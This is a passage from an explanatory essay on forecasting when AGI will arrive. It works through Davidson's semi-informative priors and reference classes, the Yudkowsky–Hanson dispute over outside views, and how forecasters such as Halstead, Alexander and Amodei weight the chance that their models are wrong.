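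Call the unknown yearly chance of building AGI *p*. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1). By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that, after *n* failed years, the next *m* years fail as well. Subtracting that from 1 gives Laplace's rule:

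chance of AGI within *m* more years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers have now failed to build AGI for about 70 years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or 12.3%, chance that they will succeed in the next 10. When Davidson wrote, they had failed for 64 years, and the rule gave 16/81, or about 20%, for the 16 years to 2036.

He thought the figure far too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet on record, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have put both figures much lower. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts two years, the chance for the first ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

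### A better starting guess

Laplace's even spread over *p* has the same effect as having seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson kept the imaginary success and added imaginary failures until the starting chance, which he calls the first-trial probability, *f*, looked reasonable. Setting *f* to 1/300 takes one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, and in general the number of imaginary failures is 1/*f* − 1. Each real failure then adds one to the failure count.

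Let *F* be the total number of failures, real and imaginary, so that *F* = 1/*f* − 1 + *n*. The chance that next year fails is *F*/(*F* + 1). If it does, the chance that the year after fails is (*F* + 1)/(*F* + 2), and so on. When *m* of these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving *F*/(*F* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*F* + *m*), or:

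chance of AGI within *m* more years = *m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. The table compares the ten-year chance at the start of the field with today's.

| First-trial probability | First ten years of research | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success and barely change that of someone who expected a long wait. The table gives little support to the argument that AGI must be very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for so long without success. Even Laplace's rule, which was far too optimistic about 1956, gives a 12.3% chance for the next decade after those failures. A forecaster would reach 1% only by assuming, before counting the failures, that AGI would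 probably take many centuries.

The chance reaches 50% when *m* equals *F*, so *F* is also the median wait. With *f* at 1/300, the median wait was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years now. Each year without AGI moves the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the failure makes the task look harder.

Davidson found that the two other settings in his framework matter less. One is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success. With one imaginary success, the chance for the following year falls to 1/200. With a tenth of a success it falls to 1/1100, which Davidson thought too large a drop, and with ten it falls only to 1/110, which he thought too small a drop. He preferred values between a half and one.

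The other setting is the year to start counting from. If *f* is 1/100, moving the start to 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a brain, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, cuts it to 0.22%. That calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, starting in 5000 BC gave 5%.

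### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the answer, and the reference classes enter through it. Davidson used four.

He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. The 11 successful efforts he listed took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes *f* 1/300. His optimistic estimate assumes a 50% chance within 50 years, which makes *f* 1/50. He also set a floor of 1/3000, because he thought it unreasonable to give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central goal in 100 years.

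Two other reference classes give upper limits on *f*. Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten technologies that would transform society, and Davidson expects fewer than one of them to succeed in two decades, so he caps *f* at about 1/100. Few developments in history have been as far-reaching as AGI would be. Counting two of them, and allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, gives a cap of about 1/130.

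The best data come from the least similar class. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture of note has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Putting each figure into the formula, with 70 failed years behind and ten ahead, gives these results:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within ten years |
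|---|---|---|
| Goals of a scientific field, floor | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| Goals of a scientific field, cautious | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Goals of a scientific field, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Transformative developments | at most 1/130 | at most 4.8% |
| Technologies now under way | at most 1/100 | at most 5.6% |

Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's estimate could be three times higher or lower than his.

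### Counting effort instead of years

AGI seems more likely to arrive in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. He used a percentage because discoveries tend to get harder to make as a field matures, so a fixed number of researchers achieves less. If the field grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

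To choose *f* for these trials, he assumed that his yearly figures would be right for a field growing at a typical pace. He took that pace to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014. Published papers suggested that AI research was growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when each year counts as one trial. The same adjustment raises the chance for the next ten years from 2.6% to about 5%.

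Davidson's third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. To convert computation into research, he used the image-recognition study that Cotra had also used. Over seven years, the efficiency of algorithms had doubled about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research. He expected the price of computation to fall another 100-fold by 2036, and calculated a 7% chance of AGI by then if the largest training run cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

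He also tried versions based on the lifetime and evolution anchors. One version starts counting failures only from the first training run that used as much computation as a brain does in two weeks. That run happened so recently that few failures count against the chance of success. Averaging over these versions brought his computation-based estimate to 15%. This approach borrows from the inside view, and Davidson acknowledged that it departs from the spirit of his method.

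To combine the three definitions, he gave each a starting weight, then shifted weight away from any that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. Suppose a forecaster using yearly trials starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of no AGI by 2020 is 12% for 1/10, 61% for 1/100 and 94% for 1/1000. Scaling those chances to add up to 100% gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%.

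Davidson's central estimate, which also began with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates for those years were 1% and 5%, and his high estimates were 18% and 35%. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the 8% would fall to 4.6%, mostly because 11 years would then remain instead of 16.

### What "not yet" leaves out

The person in isolation would give the same answer today whether AI could write software or only play draughts. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI can do, and listed this as a weakness. In 2021 he thought the exclusion made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still so far from AGI. Forecasters impressed by how much AI has improved since then would think it makes those figures too low.

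Davidson said his method is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Forecasters don't need a reference class to predict when a chip will hold a given number of transistors, because the count has risen steadily for decades. Those who extrapolate time horizons or coding speed-ups treat AGI the same way. The weight the outside view deserves therefore depends largely on whether those measurements track the remaining distance to AGI.

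Taking account of partial progress can also lower the estimate. Davidson considered a case in which AGI still required three separate breakthroughs, each of which had resisted 64 years of work. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8% if they are independent. But independence is a strong assumption. The calculation would give the same 0.8% if researchers had started with 1,000 such problems and already solved 997, although most people would take that record as a sign that the last three would be solved too.

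Epoch AI compared several forecasting models using figures from 2022, and one of them tried to measure partial progress toward AGI. It estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, then assumes that discoveries continue at the average rate since 1945. It gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2100, below even Davidson's 20% and far below the figure from Cotra's biological anchors. The result depends on how progress is measured, and assuming a constant rate leaves out any acceleration from larger research teams.

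The method also has not been tested on technologies whose outcomes are already known. For future research, Davidson suggested collecting what people in 1920 expected to be the century's great inventions and checking whether his formula would have given them reasonable probabilities.

### Electricity as the model

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which spread through most of the economy. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it, which they think will take decades. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity as normal too.

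They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt those products. A new method can improve quickly on a benchmark while hospitals, banks and factories take years to trust it, reorganise around it and satisfy their regulators. Electric power is their main example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

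This reference class helps estimate how long AI would take to spread, whereas Davidson's classes help estimate when AGI will be built. If AI that could do most jobs existed in 2030 and spread as electricity did, over two to four decades, it would transform the economy between 2050 and 2070. That delay matters a great deal for forecasting the full automation of labour, but it is almost no help in predicting when a company will first build a system that matches top experts, which is the subject of Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast. The class also contains only technologies that people have built, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that AGI never arrives.

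Narayanan and Kapoor went on to argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, so when AI crosses one matters less than forecasters suppose. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Both sides accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next few years would not be a normal technology.

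That agreement limits what forecasters can learn from electricity. Electric motors could not redesign a factory or train its staff, while an AI able to do any office job might do much of the work needed to adopt it. Regulators, customers and physical construction would still slow adoption, so the delay might not disappear. But whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity depends partly on whether AGI arrives, so forecasters cannot use that class to settle whether it will.

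### Reference class tennis

The dispute over whether AGI has a reference class is more than twenty years old. In an email discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough. He said the outside view worked for Kahneman's curriculum project because the class was obvious and an expert could say what had happened the last dozen times. Without an obvious class, he argued, people pick analogies after deciding what answer they want. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that nobody can usefully put a number on the date.

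For technologies with no precedent, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a reference class of events that someone predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. Researchers could count how many of those predictions came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky questioned why they should use this class rather than, for example, predictions by people whose names end in N. He also said that Hanson already had a good idea of what the collection would contain, and that whoever compiled it would have to decide case by case what belonged.

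Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that the research does not require such strictness, and he cited its warning that people nearly always think their own case is unique. He argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. His evidence came from fields where the outcomes are known, and the dispute was over whether it applies to AGI.

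Hanson later proposed his own reference class, past jumps in growth rates. The size of animal brains once doubled every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these jumps he projected another, after which the economy would double every week or two. Epoch AI's comparison includes a model that builds on this work and estimates how many times the economy will double before the next jump. The model gives a 21% chance of AGI by 2100.

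Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, used "reference class tennis" to describe disputes over which past cases are the right comparison. A commenter called taw had dismissed the idea of self-improving AI by grouping it with beliefs in a coming new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that predictions of business as usual will look foolish. Whatever happens, one of these classes will seem right in hindsight.

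He contrasted this with Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early and finished one day early, as they had before. A student's essays are similar enough that the past ones will probably predict the next, but farming and self-improving AI are too different for that. Experiments on homework also don't justify telling people to ignore other arguments about AI.

In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent years engaging with arguments beyond his projection. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a scale, with outside views using surface features that have proved useful in many settings and inside views using longer chains of reasoning about internal workings. He suggested comparing the track records of the concepts each side relied on, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

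Yudkowsky's complaint about motivated choices applies to Davidson's method. Davidson wrote that he sometimes adjusted his inputs until the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable, so his expectations about AGI helped shape a figure meant to come from history. His reviewers proposed other classes, including immortality, teleportation, and the time from first conception of a technology to its realisation. The last includes computers, which took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and powered flight, which took more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. The estimated chance of AGI in the next ten years is 5.6% if the typical wait is a century and 0.4% if it is 2,300 years.

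Yudkowsky preferred instead to use causal reasoning that yields only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly. That may be wise, but someone who must give a probability for 2036 can't get one this way. Davidson used several weak reference classes, stated how much he trusted each, and published a calculator so that readers could substitute their own figures. A critic can see which choice of class produced the number and change that choice.

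### Should forecasters drop the term?

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote that he had come to think the phrase "outside view" did more harm than good. He had heard people use it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His list of things people called the inside view was equally mixed, and Cotra's model appeared on both lists.

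His main worry was that calling a forecast an "outside view" can give it credibility from experiments that don't support it. Those experiments support forecasting from a large class of closely similar cases, whereas someone who says "on the outside view, AGI soon is unlikely" may be relying only on a sense that the idea is weird. He cited Davidson's four classes as a case where the speaker has more than that to go on. He recommended that people stop using both terms and name the method they actually used.

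One reviewer of the post agreed with much of it but thought a permanent ban went too far. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to give those words up. The reviewer thought it would be enough for speakers to say what they mean and for listeners to ask. Kokotajlo called this more moderate proposal sensible but stood by his own.

Another commenter found the broad distinction useful as long as nobody assumed that one side was better. This commenter used "outside view" for reasoning based on patterns and "inside view" for reasoning based on mechanisms. By that definition, a straight line through METR's time horizons is as much an outside view as Davidson's estimate, even though it extends a single trend rather than using a record of how similar projects turned out.

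## How is the chance that the model is wrong worked into the number?

A forecaster who has built a model of AI progress and worked out a base rate holds two probabilities for the same event. Suppose the model gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, and the forecaster would say 10% on learning that the model was wrong. That second figure is the fallback forecast. The standard rule weights each figure by the chance that it is the one to use:

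P(AGI by year *t*) = P(model right) × model output + P(model wrong) × fallback forecast

A forecaster who gives the model a 75% chance of being right ends up at 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. Rearranging the rule shows how far doubt moves the forecast:

change in forecast = P(model wrong) × (fallback forecast − model output)

Here the forecast falls by 25% of 50 points, or 12.5 points. If the fallback had also been 60%, the forecast would have stayed at 60% no matter how little the forecaster trusted the model.

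The rule follows from the axioms of probability, so nobody disputes the arithmetic. Forecasters disagree about how far to trust the model and what to believe if it is wrong, and the model can't supply either input.

### Where the rule comes from

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied the rule to scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe extremely low. Physicists were then preparing to run the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and some people feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth.

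Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possible flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure and comes almost entirely from the chance that the report is wrong.

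Hidden flaws may well be more common than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals scrutinized papers as closely as the top ones do, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them, and many flaws never lead to a retraction. One safety argument for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make a 0.3% chance overall. The safety case for that collider did contain a flaw, which was discovered only after the machine had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. The corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Similarly, finding an error in an AGI model does not by itself show that the model's dates are wrong.

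Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because two pieces of software used different units. The model behind *AI 2027* had gaps in its equations and a bug in its code, which are failures of model and calculation. Its theory might also fail if more effective compute stops making AI more capable.

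Estimating each source of doubt separately can show that the total doubt is larger than it seems. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory a 90% chance of being good enough, the equations an 80% chance of being good enough if the theory is, and the code a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that the whole model is sound is then only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%.

No model of AI progress is right in every detail, so forecasters need a looser standard. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts what matters to the required precision. A model of AI might be adequate for judging whether AGI is likely this century but not for choosing between 2028 and 2032, so a forecaster can reasonably trust it more for the first question.

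Two years later, Alexander (2010) made a similar case in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined that the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight had a model that gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Even someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because political scientists get confused, programmers write bugs, and website staff mix up which candidate has which chance, each more often than once in a billion times. He therefore distinguished the confidence inside an argument from the confidence someone should have in its conclusion.

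He also worked out how far a strong argument can lower a probability for someone who doesn't fully trust it. Commenters had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and one put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10²⁵. Alexander replied that if the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, it can lower the probability of disaster by a factor of 100 at most, because in the other 1% of cases the reader's original probability still applies.

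### Objections to the rule

Doubt about a model should move its forecast back towards the starting point, because weak evidence should move a forecast less than strong evidence. Alexander gave the example of a madman who says an angel has given the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody would accept that figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too high as too low. Alexander made an exception for lotteries. Someone who thinks Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning may be wrong about how the lottery works, but the mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

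Ord and colleagues accept that the objection succeeds in general. They defend a one-sided adjustment only for extreme probabilities. If a report gives a probability of one in a billion, practically any fallback is higher, and if it gives 99.9999%, practically any fallback is lower. If a model gives AGI a 60% chance, the fallback could be higher or lower, so the direction of the adjustment depends on the fallback.

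They also say the adjustment matters little for mid-range probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the chance of a flaw is tiny. If a model that gives 70% has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the adjustment changes the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whatever probability the forecaster would use if the model were wrong. If the chance of a flaw is one in five, the final forecast can be anywhere from 56% to 76%. Few people would give a model of AI progress less than a one in five chance of a serious mistake, so the adjustment matters for AGI forecasts even though their probabilities are far above one in a billion.

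Another worry is that the adjustments never end, because the rule is itself an argument that might be flawed. Ord and colleagues tested this by supposing a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk would still rise a hundredfold, to about one in ten million. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first. With AGI, this would require a second model that doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

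Yudkowsky approached the same problem by asking how much certainty anyone can justify. In *Infinite Certainty*, he wrote that someone who is 99.99% confident should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He did not think anyone could do that with statements like "53 is a prime number". *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* replied that this statement can be checked. If 53 were not prime, it would be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and it is not. That proof is short enough to leave little room for error, but a model with 33 parameters leaves much more.

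In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky measured confidence by the logarithm of the odds, so that equal steps require equal evidence. On that scale, moving from 99.99% to 99.999% takes as much evidence as moving from 50% to 91%, and reaching 100% would take an infinite amount. A model can still return 100%, as the simple table of nine dates for the Automated Coder did for February 2032. Giving the model 80% of the weight and a fallback estimate of 40% the other 20% lowers that 100% to 88%.

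General warnings about overconfidence can also do damage. One participant in an online debate about overconfidence had studied the Amanda Knox murder case in detail and arrived at a probability of 0.001, then backed off because others, who had offered no evidence about the case, thought any such number too confident. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about the question "what if you're wrong?" He thinks it is useful as a routine check, but people can ask it just as forcefully after a forecaster has corrected an error as before, and it is much harder to see in which direction one is probably wrong.

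Yudkowsky also objected to giving a bad model even a small weight, and thought people should discard Cotra's biological anchors altogether. In the rule, that means setting the chance that the model is right to zero and using only the fallback. The difference can be large, since even 10% trust in a model that gives 90% contributes 9 percentage points to the final forecast. But forecasters who discard the model still need a number. Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who makes plans acts as though some dates were more likely than others, and he did not expect his own intuitive probabilities to be very good.

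### Halstead's ten points

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, adjusted his model's output by hand. The model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder (AC) arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

He thought unknown problems should make AC later, and that weaknesses in AI's reasoning and alignment might hold it back even as its technical skill improved. But he also expected companies to spend more on computing than the model assumed, and early results from an unpublished test suggested that AI was already about as good as human experts at some research judgements. He didn't publish how much he trusted the model or what his fallback was, but the rule can be used to work out which combinations of the two would produce his numbers.

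Both figures fell by 10 points, so the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the gap between the model's output and the fallback estimate, must equal 10 points. If that chance is 20%, the gap is 50 points and the fallback estimates are 20% and 40%. If it is 50%, the gap is 20 points and the fallback estimates are 50% and 70%.

| Trust in the model | Fallback for January 2030 | Fallback for January 2035 | Final forecast |
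|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 60% and 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% and 80% |
| 67% | 40% | 60% | 60% and 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% and 80% |
| 86% | 0% | 20% | 60% and 80% |

On this reading, Halstead's trust in his model can be at most 6/7, or about 86%. The fallback probability can't be below zero, so the gap between it and the model's probability for 2030 is at most 70 points, and the doubt must be at least 10/70. Any level of trust from zero to 6/7 fits the published numbers, so they aren't enough to work out his actual level of trust.

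His level of trust in the model would matter as soon as he learned something new. Suppose a colleague found an error that made the model useless. With 80% trust, Halstead's forecast for 2030 would fall from 60% to 20%, and with 50% trust it would fall only to 50%. If he instead improved the model and its output rose from 70% to 80%, his forecast would rise by 8 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Readers could therefore estimate his trust from how much his forecast moved when the model's output changed over several updates, if his fallback stayed the same. Forecasters could make this easier by publishing their level of trust alongside the forecast.

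The reconstruction is sensitive to rounding. If "nearly 90%" means 88%, then 80% trust requires a 2035 fallback of 48% instead of 40%. The reconstruction also assumes equal trust at both dates, so the fallback has to rise by 20 points between 2030 and 2035 at every level of trust, because the model output and the final forecast both do. A base rate like Davidson's would rise by only a point or two. But 85.5% trust with fallbacks of 1% in 2030 and 2% in 2035 would give 60% and 77%, which is close enough to Halstead's numbers that a very low base rate remains possible.

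### Choosing the fallback

In Alexander's example, the reader goes back to knowing nothing when the election model turns out to be nonsense. But an AGI forecaster whose model fails still knows a lot, including how well current systems write code and how fast they have improved. The fallback estimate should use all of that evidence and leave out only the conclusions that depended on the model. A base rate like Davidson's uses none of it, so on its own it is probably too low for someone who has watched AI automate much of a software company's work.

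Models can also be wrong in different ways, and the fallback has to average over them. Suppose a forecaster learns that a model is wrong but not why. They might see a 50% chance that progress is about to stall, a 25% chance that AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, and a 25% chance that AI speeds it up more. If the probability of AGI by 2035 is 5%, 40% and 90% in those three cases, the fallback is 2.5% + 10% + 22.5% = 35%.

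A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's dialogue sorted errors into two kinds by how to correct them. Forecasters who have misread some evidence should undo whatever change it made to their beliefs. If they failed to consider the right possibility, they can ask what the overlooked possibilities are likely to have in common, even though they can't list them. The reader thought the second kind of error was far more common.

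Another model can serve as the fallback, as long as it does not share the weakness that worries the forecaster. For example, the AI Futures Project's replacement for the *AI 2027* model gives later dates largely because it expects AI to help less before coding is fully automated. Someone worried about that part of the old model could have used a model like the new one as a fallback. That fallback would have been little use to someone who doubted that such models can forecast AGI at all, because the same group built both on much the same view of what drives progress.

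The rule also works with more than two terms, as long as the weights add up to 100%. A forecaster might give a weight of 50% to a favourite model with an estimate of 70%, 30% to a rival model with an estimate of 30%, and 20% to a base rate of 5%. The result is 35 + 9 + 1 = 45%. The base rate is still needed because both models could be wrong.

Many people use 50% as a fallback when they have no better estimate, because it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Alexander used it for the election, which had two candidates, though he noted that incumbents in the American Congress win about 90% of the time. For AGI, a 50% fallback is a strong opinion. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and the forecaster is 60% confident in the model. With a 50% fallback, the forecast is 26%, and 20 of those points come from the fallback. Doubting the model, with no other information, would have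 more than doubled the forecast. With a 5% fallback, the forecast would be 8%.

A 50% fallback can't be neutral for every date. A forecaster who uses it for both 2030 and 2035 is ruling out arrival in the years between, because the cumulative probability doesn't rise. Similarly, TED-AI, which matches top experts, is harder to build than AC, so using 50% for both by 2030 would rule out AC arriving by then without TED-AI. A usable fallback is a second forecast, with probabilities that vary by year and milestone.

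### Counting the same doubt twice

Forecasters often allow for uncertainty in several places and can easily count the same doubt twice. For example, someone who fears that growth in time horizons might slow could widen the range for that parameter, which delays AGI in some of the simulated runs, and then also take ten percentage points off the resulting probability for the same reason. Ideally, the allowance for the model being wrong covers only what its input ranges leave out.

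A forecast can also be discounted for model error more than once as it passes from person to person. Suppose a model's estimate is 70%. Its author puts 80% weight on it and 20% on a fallback estimate of 20%, then publishes 60%. A reader who treats the 60% as raw model output and applies the same discount gets 52%, and the next reader who does so gets about 46%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A reader may have good reason to trust the author less than the author does, but should start from the 70% and the reasons behind it.

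Using other forecasters' estimates as the fallback causes a similar problem. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommended keeping two figures separate, such as 0.8 "by my lights" and 0.6 after allowing for other people's views. The contributor thought publishing the first was usually more helpful, since others can then combine it with their own.

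Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, deserve equal weight. Their own views are 80%, 40% and 80%, which average 67%. But suppose A has already averaged in B's view and publishes 60%. If C then averages A's 60%, B's 40% and C's own 80%, the result is 60%, because C has unknowingly given B's view half of the total weight instead of a third.

### Three informal versions

Most forecasters never write down a probability that their model is wrong. They adjust the answer intuitively or leave some probability unassigned, and applying the rule helps to show what they are assuming.

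A non-expert who posted his working on the Effective Altruism Forum before 2025 came closest to following the rule. He spent about 40 hours forecasting AGI and transformative AI. For transformative AI, he built an inside view using a version of Cotra's biological anchors for the case where neural networks basically work, and gut feeling for the rest. He built an outside view from other people's forecasts, including Davidson's priors, surveys of AI researchers, and individuals who expected AGI unusually early or late.

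He then listed biases that might have affected him and adjusted for them. He delayed the inside view's timeline by three years and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and he delayed the outside view's timeline by seven years. The final forecast gave 20% of the weight to the adjusted inside view, 40% to the adjusted outside view and 40% to the unadjusted outside view. He left half of the outside view's weight unadjusted because the adjustments felt like an inside view. The final forecast gave transformative AI a 5% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, and AGI a 7% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2050.

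In effect, he gave his own model 20% of the weight and other people's forecasts the rest. He warned that this split was fairly arbitrary and that the result depended heavily on which forecasts he included. Nearly all of them came from one community, which had also shaped his inside view, so they were less independent of his model than the weights imply. One commenter pointed out that he had given 10% each to people with early and late dates without explaining why their reasoning was good. Others criticized one step in his model, the 57% chance that AGI would not transform the world, which he had calculated by multiplying 90%, 70% and 90%. The weighting reduced the effect of any mistake in that step, which directly affected only a fifth of the forecast.

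Alexander's own forecast, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), has no explicit weights. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives specific reasons it might come later than he expects, such as a shortage of computing power from about 2028 or AI's lack of a good way to keep learning on the job. His main reason for allowing for dates after 2045 is "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". He also mentions a habit of assuming that nothing ever happens, which he admits he applies naively, and a wish to leave room for the views of intelligent people who expect slower change, such as the group behind *AI as Normal Technology*.

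Suppose Alexander's picture, if right, makes AGI certain by 2045. The 25% he leaves for after 2045 is then the smallest amount of doubt about that picture that fits his forecast. His doubt would be 25% if he thought that AGI had no chance of arriving by 2045 if the picture is wrong. If he thought it still had an even chance, his doubt would be 50%, because AGI would arrive by 2045 in half of the cases where he is wrong.

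Alexander may also have counted some doubt twice in his forecast. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". Lifland had already moved his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. If Alexander's late tail covers the same mistakes, his forecast includes that adjustment twice. He can't easily check, because he formed the whole forecast by judgement.

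Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, left a much smaller remainder. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He put about 5% on disruptions that could delay it by a decade, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He put another 5% on AI not fully mastering tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

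Those two items use up the whole 10%. Read literally, the forecast leaves no room for a mistake that Amodei hasn't thought of, and Alexander's late tail is mostly there to cover that kind of mistake. The literal reading may be unfair, since Amodei was speaking off the cuff in round numbers, and he did say that the world is too unpredictable to go much above 90%. But adding a 10% chance that his model is wrong, and using a 40% forecast in that case, would lower his 90% only to 85%. Alexander's forecast for the same ten years is a little over 50%, even though his AGI is an easier target. His median estimate is that AI will need four more years after AGI to outdo the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. The two men therefore disagree about much more than how much to allow for error. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so readers have a reason to decide for themselves how much to trust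 his forecast.

### Wars and other foreseeable shocks

Amodei's two reasons for doubt belong in different parts of the calculation. If AI can't learn tasks that are hard to check, he is wrong about how AI improves. An invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, could delay AGI by years even if he is right about how chips and research lead to better AI, because there would be far fewer chips than the forecaster assumed.

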